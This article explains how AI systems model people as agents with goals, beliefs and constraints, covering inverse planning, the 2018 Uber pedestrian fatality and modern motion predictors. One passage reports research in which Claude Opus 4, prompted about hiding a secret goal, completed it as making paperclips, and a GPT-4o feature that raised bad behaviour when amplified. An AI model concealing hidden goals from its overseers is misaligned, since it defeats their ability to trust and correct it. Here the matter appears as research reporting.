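# How AI Systems Model People and Other Agents as Having Goals and Constraints

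## What it means to model someone as having goals and constraints

AI systems that act among people, such as self-driving cars, household robots and chatbots, need to anticipate what those people will do. One way is to represent a person as an agent who wants certain outcomes, holds certain beliefs and works within certain limits. Psychologists call this ability "theory of mind" in humans, and researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science have built machine versions of it. Some consist of a few assumptions that an engineer wrote down, while others form inside a neural network during training without anyone designing them.

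Suppose a woman is walking down an office corridor towards a closed door, carrying a large box with a second box on top. A delivery robot next to the door has to decide whether to stay where it is, so it needs to predict where she will be in three seconds.

The least computationally demanding way to predict where a person will walk is to extend a straight line from her current position, using her current velocity. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, rates such constant-velocity models as acceptable over short horizons and where the surroundings have little influence on the motion. A closed door in her path has a large influence, but the model ignores it and may well predict that she will be on the far side in three seconds.

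Another method relies on what people usually do at doors, which is to reach for the handle, push and walk through. A schema is a stored pattern for a type of agent or situation, such as "pedestrians cross at crosswalks." *Psychological status of the script concept* (Abelson, 1981) describes a script as a simple schema that holds a stereotyped sequence of events. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used scripts in SAM, a program for understanding language. The standard example, from Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, is a restaurant visit in which the customer enters, finds a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Scripts can branch (the customer may pay the cashier or the waitress), so they are less rigid than a plain list. But the ordinary door script still predicts that the woman will reach for the handle, even though both her hands are under a box.

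The robot's model can instead start from what she is trying to do. She wants to get the boxes into the room, she thinks the door is unlocked, and she cannot use her hands, so only a few actions make sense. She might turn around and push the door with her back, put the boxes down, or ask for help. A robot with this model would leave space for her to turn around.

### The parts of an agent model

A world model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen next. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The paper separates the physical world from the social one, where beliefs, goals and norms govern what happens. An agent model is the part of a world model that represents another agent and predicts what it will do, and a human model is an agent model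 of a person or of people in general. A chatbot's model of the person it is talking to is a user model. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses "mental world model" for an AI agent's representation of the mental states of users or other agents, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) criticises research on world models for focusing mostly on the physical world.

A goal is an outcome that the model represents the agent as pursuing. Engineers often write it as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. A belief is something the modelled agent thinks is true, and it may be false. A constraint is something the agent will not or cannot do, whatever its goal. For example, a woman holding boxes at a closed door cannot free a hand, and she presumably will not kick the door in, though she could.

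Goals and beliefs alone don't determine an action. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that a friend who wants to make you coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush in the garden. This would eventually achieve the goal, but no observer expects it. An agent model rules out such actions through its planner, the assumed procedure, rational or not, by which an agent turns goals and beliefs into actions. Models usually assume that the agent chooses efficient actions, and infants seem to assume this too. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that one-year-olds, before they reason about beliefs, relate an action, its goal and the constraints of the situation by assuming that people take the most efficient means available.

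People don't always choose the best action, so many AI models assume noisy rationality instead of perfect rationality. In these models, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, and a parameter called beta sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When beta is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose any action, and as beta grows, it becomes nearly certain to choose the best one.

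### What the goal-based description buys and what it assumes

The main advantage is that a designer can change one part of the model and run the planner again. If she believes the door is locked, the model predicts that she will stop before reaching it and put the boxes down to look for a key, even though her position, her speed and the state of the lock are unchanged. The constant-velocity model has no input for this belief. A script could have a branch for locked doors, but somebody must have written that branch or learned it from examples.

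Schank made the same distinction in the 1970s. In one of his two-sentence test stories, John wanted to become chief supervisor at the plant, and he decided to go and get some arsenic. Readers have no script for this situation, but they can follow the story because they know the general goal, power, and some of the plans that lead to it. Schank therefore used scripts for familiar situations and plans for new ones.

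Attributing goals also helps an observer explain surprising actions. In an example from Csibra and Gergely, you expect someone to spoon out instant coffee, but she reaches for the box of tea bags instead. You might revise your view of her goal and conclude that she is making tea, or revise your view of her beliefs and conclude that she wants coffee but is wrong about what is in the box. These explanations call for different responses, since it would be kind to tell her if she is mistaken. Working backwards from observed actions to the goals, beliefs or constraints that would make them likely is called inverse planning.

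The backward step is often ambiguous, as a real experiment much like the corridor scene shows. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult with full hands bang into the closed doors of a cabinet while an 18-month-old watched. Children opened the doors more often than in a control condition. But Bridgers and Gweon (2018) point out in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* that the adult might have been trying to get round the cabinet, or banging into it for fun. They also note that a clear goal did not guarantee help. When the adult tried to sit on a chair with a bottle on the seat, hardly any child moved the bottle. They speculate that the children had practised opening the cabinet but not clearing the chair. A helper needs to model what would fix the problem as well as what the person wants.

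Sources disagree somewhat about how well goal-based prediction handles unfamiliar situations. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that theory of mind could handle rare situations, where methods that learn patterns of movement have too few examples, and that it can explain why a person acted, which those methods cannot. The motion-prediction survey reports that planning-based methods, which treat road users as agents optimising an objective, often struggle in such situations, including crowded roundabouts, busy public spaces and anything else outside the predefined rules. These claims can both be right, because the assumption that a person will pursue her goal by some sensible route still applies in a corridor the designers never saw, while a fixed list of goals with hand-set weights for comfort and speed may not. Cuzzolin also concedes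 that if a machine learns its theory of people from observation, it is not obvious how that theory gets beyond the observations.

### Why anyone is entitled to attribute goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic argument that we don't need to look inside people's heads to attribute goals and beliefs to them, because successfully predicting their behavior is what justifies the attribution.

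Dennett starts with three strategies for predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. By default, one assumes that the agent believes the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs an explanation, so if the woman wrongly thinks the door is locked, something like yesterday's sign should account for it.

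Dennett claims that if this strategy reliably predicts a lot of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. This seems too generous, since one could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and chose the desire to fit. His answer gives engineers a useful test. If a goal-based model of pedestrians predicts no better than assuming they walk in a straight line, its goals add no predictive power either.

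Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection. Martians who could predict every human movement from particle physics would find us as simple as thermostats, so perhaps our beliefs exist only for observers who cannot do the physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still not see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

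Dennett grants that the intentional stance has limits. It starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption as needed. It gives no stable interpretation of people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, and two rival interpretations of a person may be equally good. Dennett thinks that, for human beings, the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations is negligible in practice. That seems reasonable if the only aim is prediction, but a system meant to *serve* someone's goals faces a harder problem, because two interpretations that predict the same behaviour can imply different ways of helping. Identifiability is the question of whether the available observations could, even in principle, single out the true explanation.

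### Models a designer can read and models inside a network

In an explicit agent model, the goals, beliefs and constraints are variables that a designer can read and edit. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes LIRAS, a system that builds a new model of this kind for each situation from a description in words. The modelled agent's mental state at each time step can include its beliefs, its goals, the reward it attaches to reaching them and the costs it perceives in acting, though LIRAS can leave out mental states that the situation does not require. Two assumptions link these mental states to behaviour, namely that the agent's beliefs are consistent with what it observes and that it acts efficiently.

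An implicit agent model is one that a network forms in training, with no labelled parts. Many motion predictors use a recurrent network to compress each road user's past path into a hidden state, a list of numbers from which further layers generate the future path. None of these numbers is labelled "destination", but researchers can sometimes train an extra layer to predict a road user's intention from the hidden state, which suggests that it contains that information.

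*Social World Models* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which the state of a social scene is a structured record that includes each agent's beliefs and goals. A language model predicts the other agents' actions from that record and updates it once everyone has acted. A designer can therefore read the state but not the reasoning that changes it.

An advantage of explicit models is that when one goes wrong, someone can find the faulty assumption. Even so, learned networks now dominate the large motion-prediction benchmarks, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*.

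### Characters inside a text predictor

Large language models are the most striking example of implicit agent models. They first learn to predict how documents continue, and nobody gives them variables for people's beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why something like those variables would form anyway. In their example story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. A Claude model with only the text-prediction training ends the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this ending, the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, and what the story's implied author intends. Predicting a forum argument likewise requires some model of the people arguing. They call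 such an internal character a persona. On their account, later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

One completion is weak evidence, since the rival colleague is a stock figure and a script might produce the same ending. Evidence from inside networks is better. Marks and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature increased the model's bad behaviour and suppressing it reduced that behaviour, so the feature helps cause it. But the feature represents a type of character, so it is closer to a schema than to a belief about a particular job or door. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they suspect that the representations researchers can currently read are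 disproportionately the ones that support it.

### Simplification, misspecification and caricature

Whether a model of a person is good depends on its use. A robot sharing a corridor with people needs to predict what they will do. A chatbot company wants human-like replies, and will accept a persona that matches no actual person if the replies are good. A system meant to act on someone's behalf needs a part of the model that it can treat as what she wants, and that part should match what she would recognise as her own wishes. Psychologists may want insight into how people think, even from a model too imprecise to run as a program.

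All of these models leave things out, and usually that is fine. In Dennett's broker example, ignoring the finger movements doesn't make a prediction about the market any worse. Chu and colleagues turn this principle into a measure by judging a world model on the quality of the decisions it enables. An omission is therefore a problem only if restoring the detail would change a prediction or an action that matters. The weight of the woman's boxes doesn't affect where the robot should stand, but it matters a good deal when the robot is deciding whether to offer to carry one.

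Misspecification is a more serious fault, in which the set of agents the model can represent does not include the real one. Suppose the robot's model allows two goals, going through the door and walking past it, but the woman intends to leave the boxes on the floor outside. Watching her for longer will not help, because the model will favor whichever wrong goal fits her behavior better, possibly with great confidence. A missing constraint can cause the same problem. If the model has no variable for full hands, the robot will infer that a woman who turns her back to the door has changed her mind, and it will roll forward into the space she is about to use.

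A caricature is a model of a person or group that keeps a few features, exaggerates them and drops the rest. Marks and colleagues got Claude Opus 4 to produce a small example. They began the model's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged any such goal. The network, which represents the Assistant as an AI, more probably drew on how AIs are portrayed in the stories in its training data.

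That network could have represented an AI with some other secret, or with none, so a caricature does not require misspecification. A model may be able to represent a richer description and still not use it. Average accuracy won't necessarily expose the fault, because a stock figure may fit most members of a group fairly well but misrepresent those who differ from it. Researchers who study simulated survey respondents have therefore had to devise separate measures of caricature.

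## A self-driving test car that assigned typical goals to road users

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is a rare public account of an explicit agent model failing, and it includes the model's prediction at each moment.

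### From a class to a path

The software first classified each object that its laser scanner (lidar), radar and cameras detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave the object the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would generally get the goal of driving along that lane with the traffic. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history (the places where it had already detected the object) to generate several possible trajectories. It updated these as new locations came in. If a predicted trajectory crossed the car's own path, the car changed its plan.

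In effect, the system had one schema per class, each with a stored goal. It did not represent beliefs, and it looked up goals by class, whereas inverse planning infers them from movement. The NTSB does not specify whether engineers wrote the goals by hand or derived them from data, but either way they worked as a short list of defaults. Using such a list takes little computation and is usually accurate, since most vehicles in a lane follow it.

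However, the software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It treated them as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project such a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict that they would cross midblock, but only while it continually detected them and classed them as a pedestrian.

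That condition mattered because the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. It then treated someone who had been walking for three seconds as a new object that had never moved.

### The last six seconds

The woman was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. The car was in the right lane at about 44 mph. The NTSB's timeline gives these classifications and predictions:

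| Seconds before impact | Class | Goal in use | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None recorded | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as are all later rows) | None | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None evident yet | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follow the lane | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Follow the lane, when the class holds | Alternates between static and the left lane |
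| 2.6 | Bicycle | None evident yet | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follow the lane | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Follow the lane | In the car's own lane |

For about four seconds, every path the software predicted for her had her either standing still or travelling up the road beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it detected that the object was partly in its lane and planned to steer around it on the right. That plan made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer get around her. The final classification correctly put her in the car's path but still gave her the goal of a cyclist riding along the lane.

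The constant-velocity model from the corridor example would probably have done better here. After a second or two of unbroken tracking, a straight line through her positions would have pointed across the road. Uber's software had a similar fallback for pedestrians with no assigned goal, but it never applied to her because the software never classed her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the software could not identify her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, and it had no jaywalking goal to assign. Adding that goal would not have corrected the prediction by itself, because the software would have assigned it only to pedestrians and never classified her as one.

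The reason the classification failed is less clear. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a system design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it says that the software could identify pedestrians and that recognising objects is hard for any such system. If the first explanation is right, the assumption about where pedestrians cross affected what the software recognised as well as what it predicted.

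### The operator and the company

The car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake hard. Avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit. In such cases, the software held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this feature, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, though no alert told the operator that it had started. After that second, the car still could not avoid a collision within the braking limit. The software was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

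The design also depended on the operator watching the road and taking over in time. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

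The Board therefore found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The Board traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

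Other protections were missing. About five months before the crash, Uber began replacing its two-person crews with single operators. It also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

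The faulty agent model was one of several failures, and other safeguards could have made up for it. The fault was also foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalking pedestrians, but its software had no goal for jaywalking.

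### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, and it kept an object's past locations when it reclassified the object. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's safety systems on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

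Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, Uber found that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but the new version included all the technical changes and some others, so it is unclear from the replay which ones mattered. The replay also tested only a case the engineers already knew about. A longer list of goals can cover jaywalking but will still omit goals nobody has thought of, such as walking into the road to pick up a dropped hat.

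### How newer systems represent intentions

Prediction errors still cause crashes. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox vehicle travelling at over 40 mph could predict that the car would keep going and plan its own path accordingly. Uber's software had made the opposite mistake, treating a moving person as static. Zoox updated its software within ten days. It does not specify whether the predictor was learned or hand-written.

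Many recent predictors have no list of goals. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the robotaxi company Waymo trained on 447,000 hours of driving. The input is the road layout, the traffic lights, and five seconds of each road user's position, heading, velocity and size. A neural network then generates the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, one small movement at a time, much as a language model generates words. Each movement depends on what all eight have done so far, so the model can represent a driver who slows down because a pedestrian has stepped out. Any goals are implicit in the network, so nobody has to list behavior such as jaywalking in advance.

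However, the training data has to include enough of it. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for data. They suspect this is partly because models need more examples to capture less common kinds of driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes systems that learn to drive by imitation as "brittle" in rare, dangerous situations. NVIDIA's own system turns camera images into a written explanation and a path for the car, with no separate hand-designed prediction stage. In simulation, it had 25 per cent fewer close encounters than a version that produced only the path.

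Explicit intentions have also returned in a new form. In *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) show camera images to a general-purpose AI model and ask what each road user will do in the next three seconds. For a pedestrian, the possible answers are to jaywalk, continue on the sidewalk, cross, turn, or stop and wait. Giving the answer to a conventional learned predictor as an extra input cut its average error by about 2 per cent overall and 8 per cent on the hardest tenth of scenes. The 8 per cent figure may overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the scenes where the original predictor had done worst, and almost any different predictor would tend to look better on those.

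The goal that was missing in Tempe is on this list, but people still wrote the list, and the software still selects the questions by class. If it misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, the questions would be whether she was about to keep moving forward, slow down, turn, stop or park. The error would probably do less damage than in 2018, since the predictor also receives her past movement and can learn to give the answers little weight.

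*GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026), which cites the Tempe crash as a reason to predict crossings earlier, provides the most direct evidence on whether learning closes the gap. Vinkestijn and You retrained existing predictors on dashcam footage from Toronto, then tested them on footage from Toronto and from other places in North America and Europe. Their main score is the probability that a predictor ranks a random person who crosses above a random person who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. One predictor, TrEP, scored 0.83 four seconds ahead in Toronto and 0.47 on the other footage. The test is small, with only 59 samples at four seconds, and these are research models rather than the software in any robotaxi. But several other predictors also fell to around chance at three and four seconds, even though the datasets labeled the pedestrians for them, while Uber's software never identified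 the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian.

Vinkestijn and You think the predictors rely too much on movement. Four seconds before the event, 38 per cent of the people who went on to cross were moving towards the road, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not. Head direction was far more informative, at 73 per cent compared with 37 per cent. The researchers therefore trained a model that takes images and text, with a prompt listing seven cues to check, including gaze, waiting and traffic lights. On the unfamiliar footage, it scored 0.63 at four seconds, better than the other predictors but still poor.

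It is also doubtful how much of this comes from inferring people's plans. Removing the gaze cue from the prompt made almost no difference on the Toronto footage, but removing the recording car's speed lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.70. A human was driving that car, so the model may partly have learned that drivers slow down for people who are about to cross.

Learned prediction therefore removes the fault in Uber's design, a fixed goal for each class, but it can still fail on behaviour or places that its training data covers poorly, so developers need a safeguard against wrong predictions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one safeguard, a separate onboard layer that checks the paths the learned driving model proposes. However, the component that predicts other road users also supplies signals for this check, so a wrong prediction could cause errors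 in both the proposed path and the check.

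## Inferring goals, beliefs and constraints from actions by inverse planning

Uber's test software looked up a road user's goal by class, while inverse planning infers the goal from the person's actions. For each goal the person might have, the model predicts how someone with that goal would probably act and compares the prediction with what the person did. It then raises the probability of goals that made the observed actions likely and lowers the probability of the others.

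### The formula and a small example

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into numbers:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal on a list, then scales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probability of each goal.

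The likelihood comes from the planner. With noisy rationality, it is

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(beta × value of the action)

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses these two formulas to model how people interpret movement. In its models, every step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the value of an action is minus the total penalty the agent can expect if it takes that action.

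Suppose a woman is standing in a long corridor with a kitchen at the left end and an exit at the right end, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. A step left would leave her two steps closer to the kitchen than a step right would. With beta at 1, the model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, to her stepping left if she wants the kitchen, and 0.12 if she wants the exit. After she steps left, the probability that she wants the kitchen rises from 0.5 to 0.88. After a second step left, it rises to 0.98.

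With beta at 0.2, one step left raises the probability of the kitchen only to 0.60, and it takes five steps to reach 0.88. Beta controls how much the observer learns from each action. If it is too high, a sidestep around a puddle shifts the probabilities too much, and if it is too low, she may reach the kitchen before the model assigns it a high probability. The result also depends on the prior. At five o'clock the observer might think the exit nine times as likely as the kitchen, and then one step left, with beta back at 1, raises the probability of the kitchen only to 0.45.

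The model predicts her next move by averaging its predictions for each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. After she takes one step left in the original example, it gives another step left a probability of 0.79. If her real goal is not on the list, for example a printer halfway to the kitchen, the model will still give the kitchen a probability of 0.98 after two steps.

### Adding beliefs

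The corridor example assumes that she knows where the kitchen is. If she might be wrong, the model cannot predict her actions from her goal alone, so it has to score combinations of goals and beliefs.

In Csibra and Gergely's tea-bag example, someone you expect to make coffee reaches for the box of tea bags. Suppose you were 90 per cent sure that she wanted coffee rather than tea, and saw a 10 per cent chance that she had mixed up the coffee and tea boxes. She would reach for the tea if she wanted tea and knew which box was which (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), or if she wanted coffee and had mixed them up (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). These are equally probable, so your confidence that she wants coffee should fall from 90 to 50 per cent. If she then opens the box and puts it back, coffee becomes much more likely again, since someone who wanted tea would have kept the box.

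People also change their beliefs as they look around, which the model needs to follow. After early work on the problem in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that infers desires, beliefs and perceptions together. For a single action, it multiplies four probabilities:

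- the prior probability of the person's initial beliefs, their desires and the situation
- the probability that they see certain things, given the situation and where they are standing
- the probability that their beliefs change in a certain way, given what they see
- the probability of the action, given their new beliefs and their desires

In one example, a hungry student is on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. From his office, he can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. He would have stopped at the Korean truck straight away if Korean food were his favourite, and stayed at the Lebanese truck if Lebanese food were. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be in the far spot. Going back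 also shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. People who watch this scene draw the same conclusions, although no Mexican truck appears in it.

### Adding constraints

The formula can include a constraint in the same way as a goal. Suppose a man walks round a lawn in 7 steps when he could have crossed it in 5. The observer knows where he is going and gives a prior of 0.2 to the hypothesis that he will not walk on grass. If he has no constraint and beta is 1, the detour has a probability of 0.12, because it takes two extra steps. If he has the constraint, the detour is certain. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 for the constraint and about 0.095 for its absence, so the probability of the constraint rises to about 0.68. A second detour would raise it to 0.95.

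This calculation compares only two explanations and omits a third, that he dislikes wet grass enough to walk up to three extra steps to avoid it. Crossing would then count as 8 steps, and he would take the 7-step detour with a probability of 0.73, not far below the probability of 1 under an absolute constraint. One short detour is therefore only weak evidence of a constraint rather than a dislike. A 20-step detour would be much stronger evidence, because someone with a mild dislike would cross. A single step on the grass reduces the probability of an absolute constraint to zero, so a designer who expects sensor errors or occasional exceptions can replace the constraint with a very large penalty for crossing.

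Inverse constraint learning applies this reasoning to whole sets of demonstrations. Typically, the algorithm takes the demonstrators' goal or reward as known and searches for prohibitions on places or actions that would make their behaviour more likely. Removing an option from a softmax planner redistributes that option's probability among the remaining ones. A candidate constraint therefore gains the most support when it rules out something the planner predicted people would do often but nobody did. For example, an easy shortcut that everyone avoids is good evidence of a constraint, far better than a long route that nobody takes.

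The constraint that best fits people's behaviour is usually absurd, because banning every route except the one they took makes that behaviour certain. The algorithm therefore needs a prior or penalty that favours few, simple constraints. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several attempts since 2021 to learn safety constraints. The reason people avoid something often doesn't matter for safety, but a helper may need to know it. For example, telling someone that walking on the grass is allowed helps if he thought it was forbidden, but not if his wheelchair would sink into it.

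An observer can also reason from known constraints to unknown goals. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used an early version of their model to infer an agent's goal and then predict what it would do when the constraints of its environment changed. Infants seem to have a basic form of this ability. According to research reviewed in the 2009 paper, infants who knew any two of an agent's goal, action and surroundings could infer the third.

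### Learning a reward function

A list of possible goals is enough to model someone walking down a corridor with two ends, but many activities involve trade-offs. A cyclist choosing a route may care about distance, hills, traffic and scenery at once. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore looks for a whole reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, instead of picking one goal from a list. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error.

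Economists have long studied the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields in its title arrived at the same softmax formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' models, a person may choose perfectly, and her choices look random only because she knows things the observer does not. If a colleague takes the longer corridor, she may have made a small mistake, or she may have heard that someone is mopping the short one. A low beta can describe either case, so it doesn't necessarily mean the person is careless.

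The main practical advantage of learning a reward function is that it can guide decisions in situations the demonstrations did not cover. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The main practical difficulty is computation. To test each candidate reward function, the algorithm has to solve a planning problem to work out how someone with that reward would behave. In a standard method, one pass over the planning problem takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a maze with 153 squares and 9 possible moves, that is about 210,000 operations, which is trivial. But the number of states grows exponentially with the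 number of quantities that describe the situation. A second problem, which more computing cannot solve, is that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Comparing the models with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning in 2009 by asking people to watch a dot move around a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls. The three experiments had 16, 16 and 23 participants.

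The first experiment used 99 animations that stopped partway, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, they saw one to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

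The researchers compared three inverse-planning models with a simple rule that the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows how closely the predictions of each correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. They fitted each model on some of the animations and scored it on others, to avoid rewarding a model just for being flexible.

| Model of the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
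|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule based on the latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because any method can infer the goal of an alien that walks straight towards it. They differed in a few cases, such as mazes where a wall stood between the alien and goals A and B, with a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the alien went round the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest movements fitted both equally well. An alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The inverse-planning models also rated A higher, while the simple rule rated A and B about equal.

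No single model of goals performed best in every case. Predicting a new route required a model that allowed for a stop on the way, such as a shop between work and home. Participants became more confident about a stop when it required a bigger detour, or when paths from several starting places passed through the same spot, and the model assigned a stop a higher probability in the same cases. Enough stops could explain any path, just as enough constraints could, so the model gives complicated goals a lower prior.

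In the first experiment, the best-fitting beta was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the model whose goal could change, though both were fitted to the same ratings. When an alien turned round halfway, the fixed-goal model could only treat the turn as a mistake, so it fit best with a lower beta, which makes the alien's actions noisier. A low beta may therefore be a sign that the model is missing a goal, and reading it as a measure of how irrational people are could be badly misleading.

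Baker and colleagues used the food trucks in 2017 to test whether people infer beliefs in the same way. Sixteen participants watched 73 short animations and rated both how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had initially believed was in the far spot. In a separate experiment, 176 participants saw the path of someone looking for his favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts were. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. For example, he might see the cart in the north spot, go to look in the west spot, then return to the north. He probably saw B first, went looking for A, found it closed in the west and settled for B, which would put C in the east.

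The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
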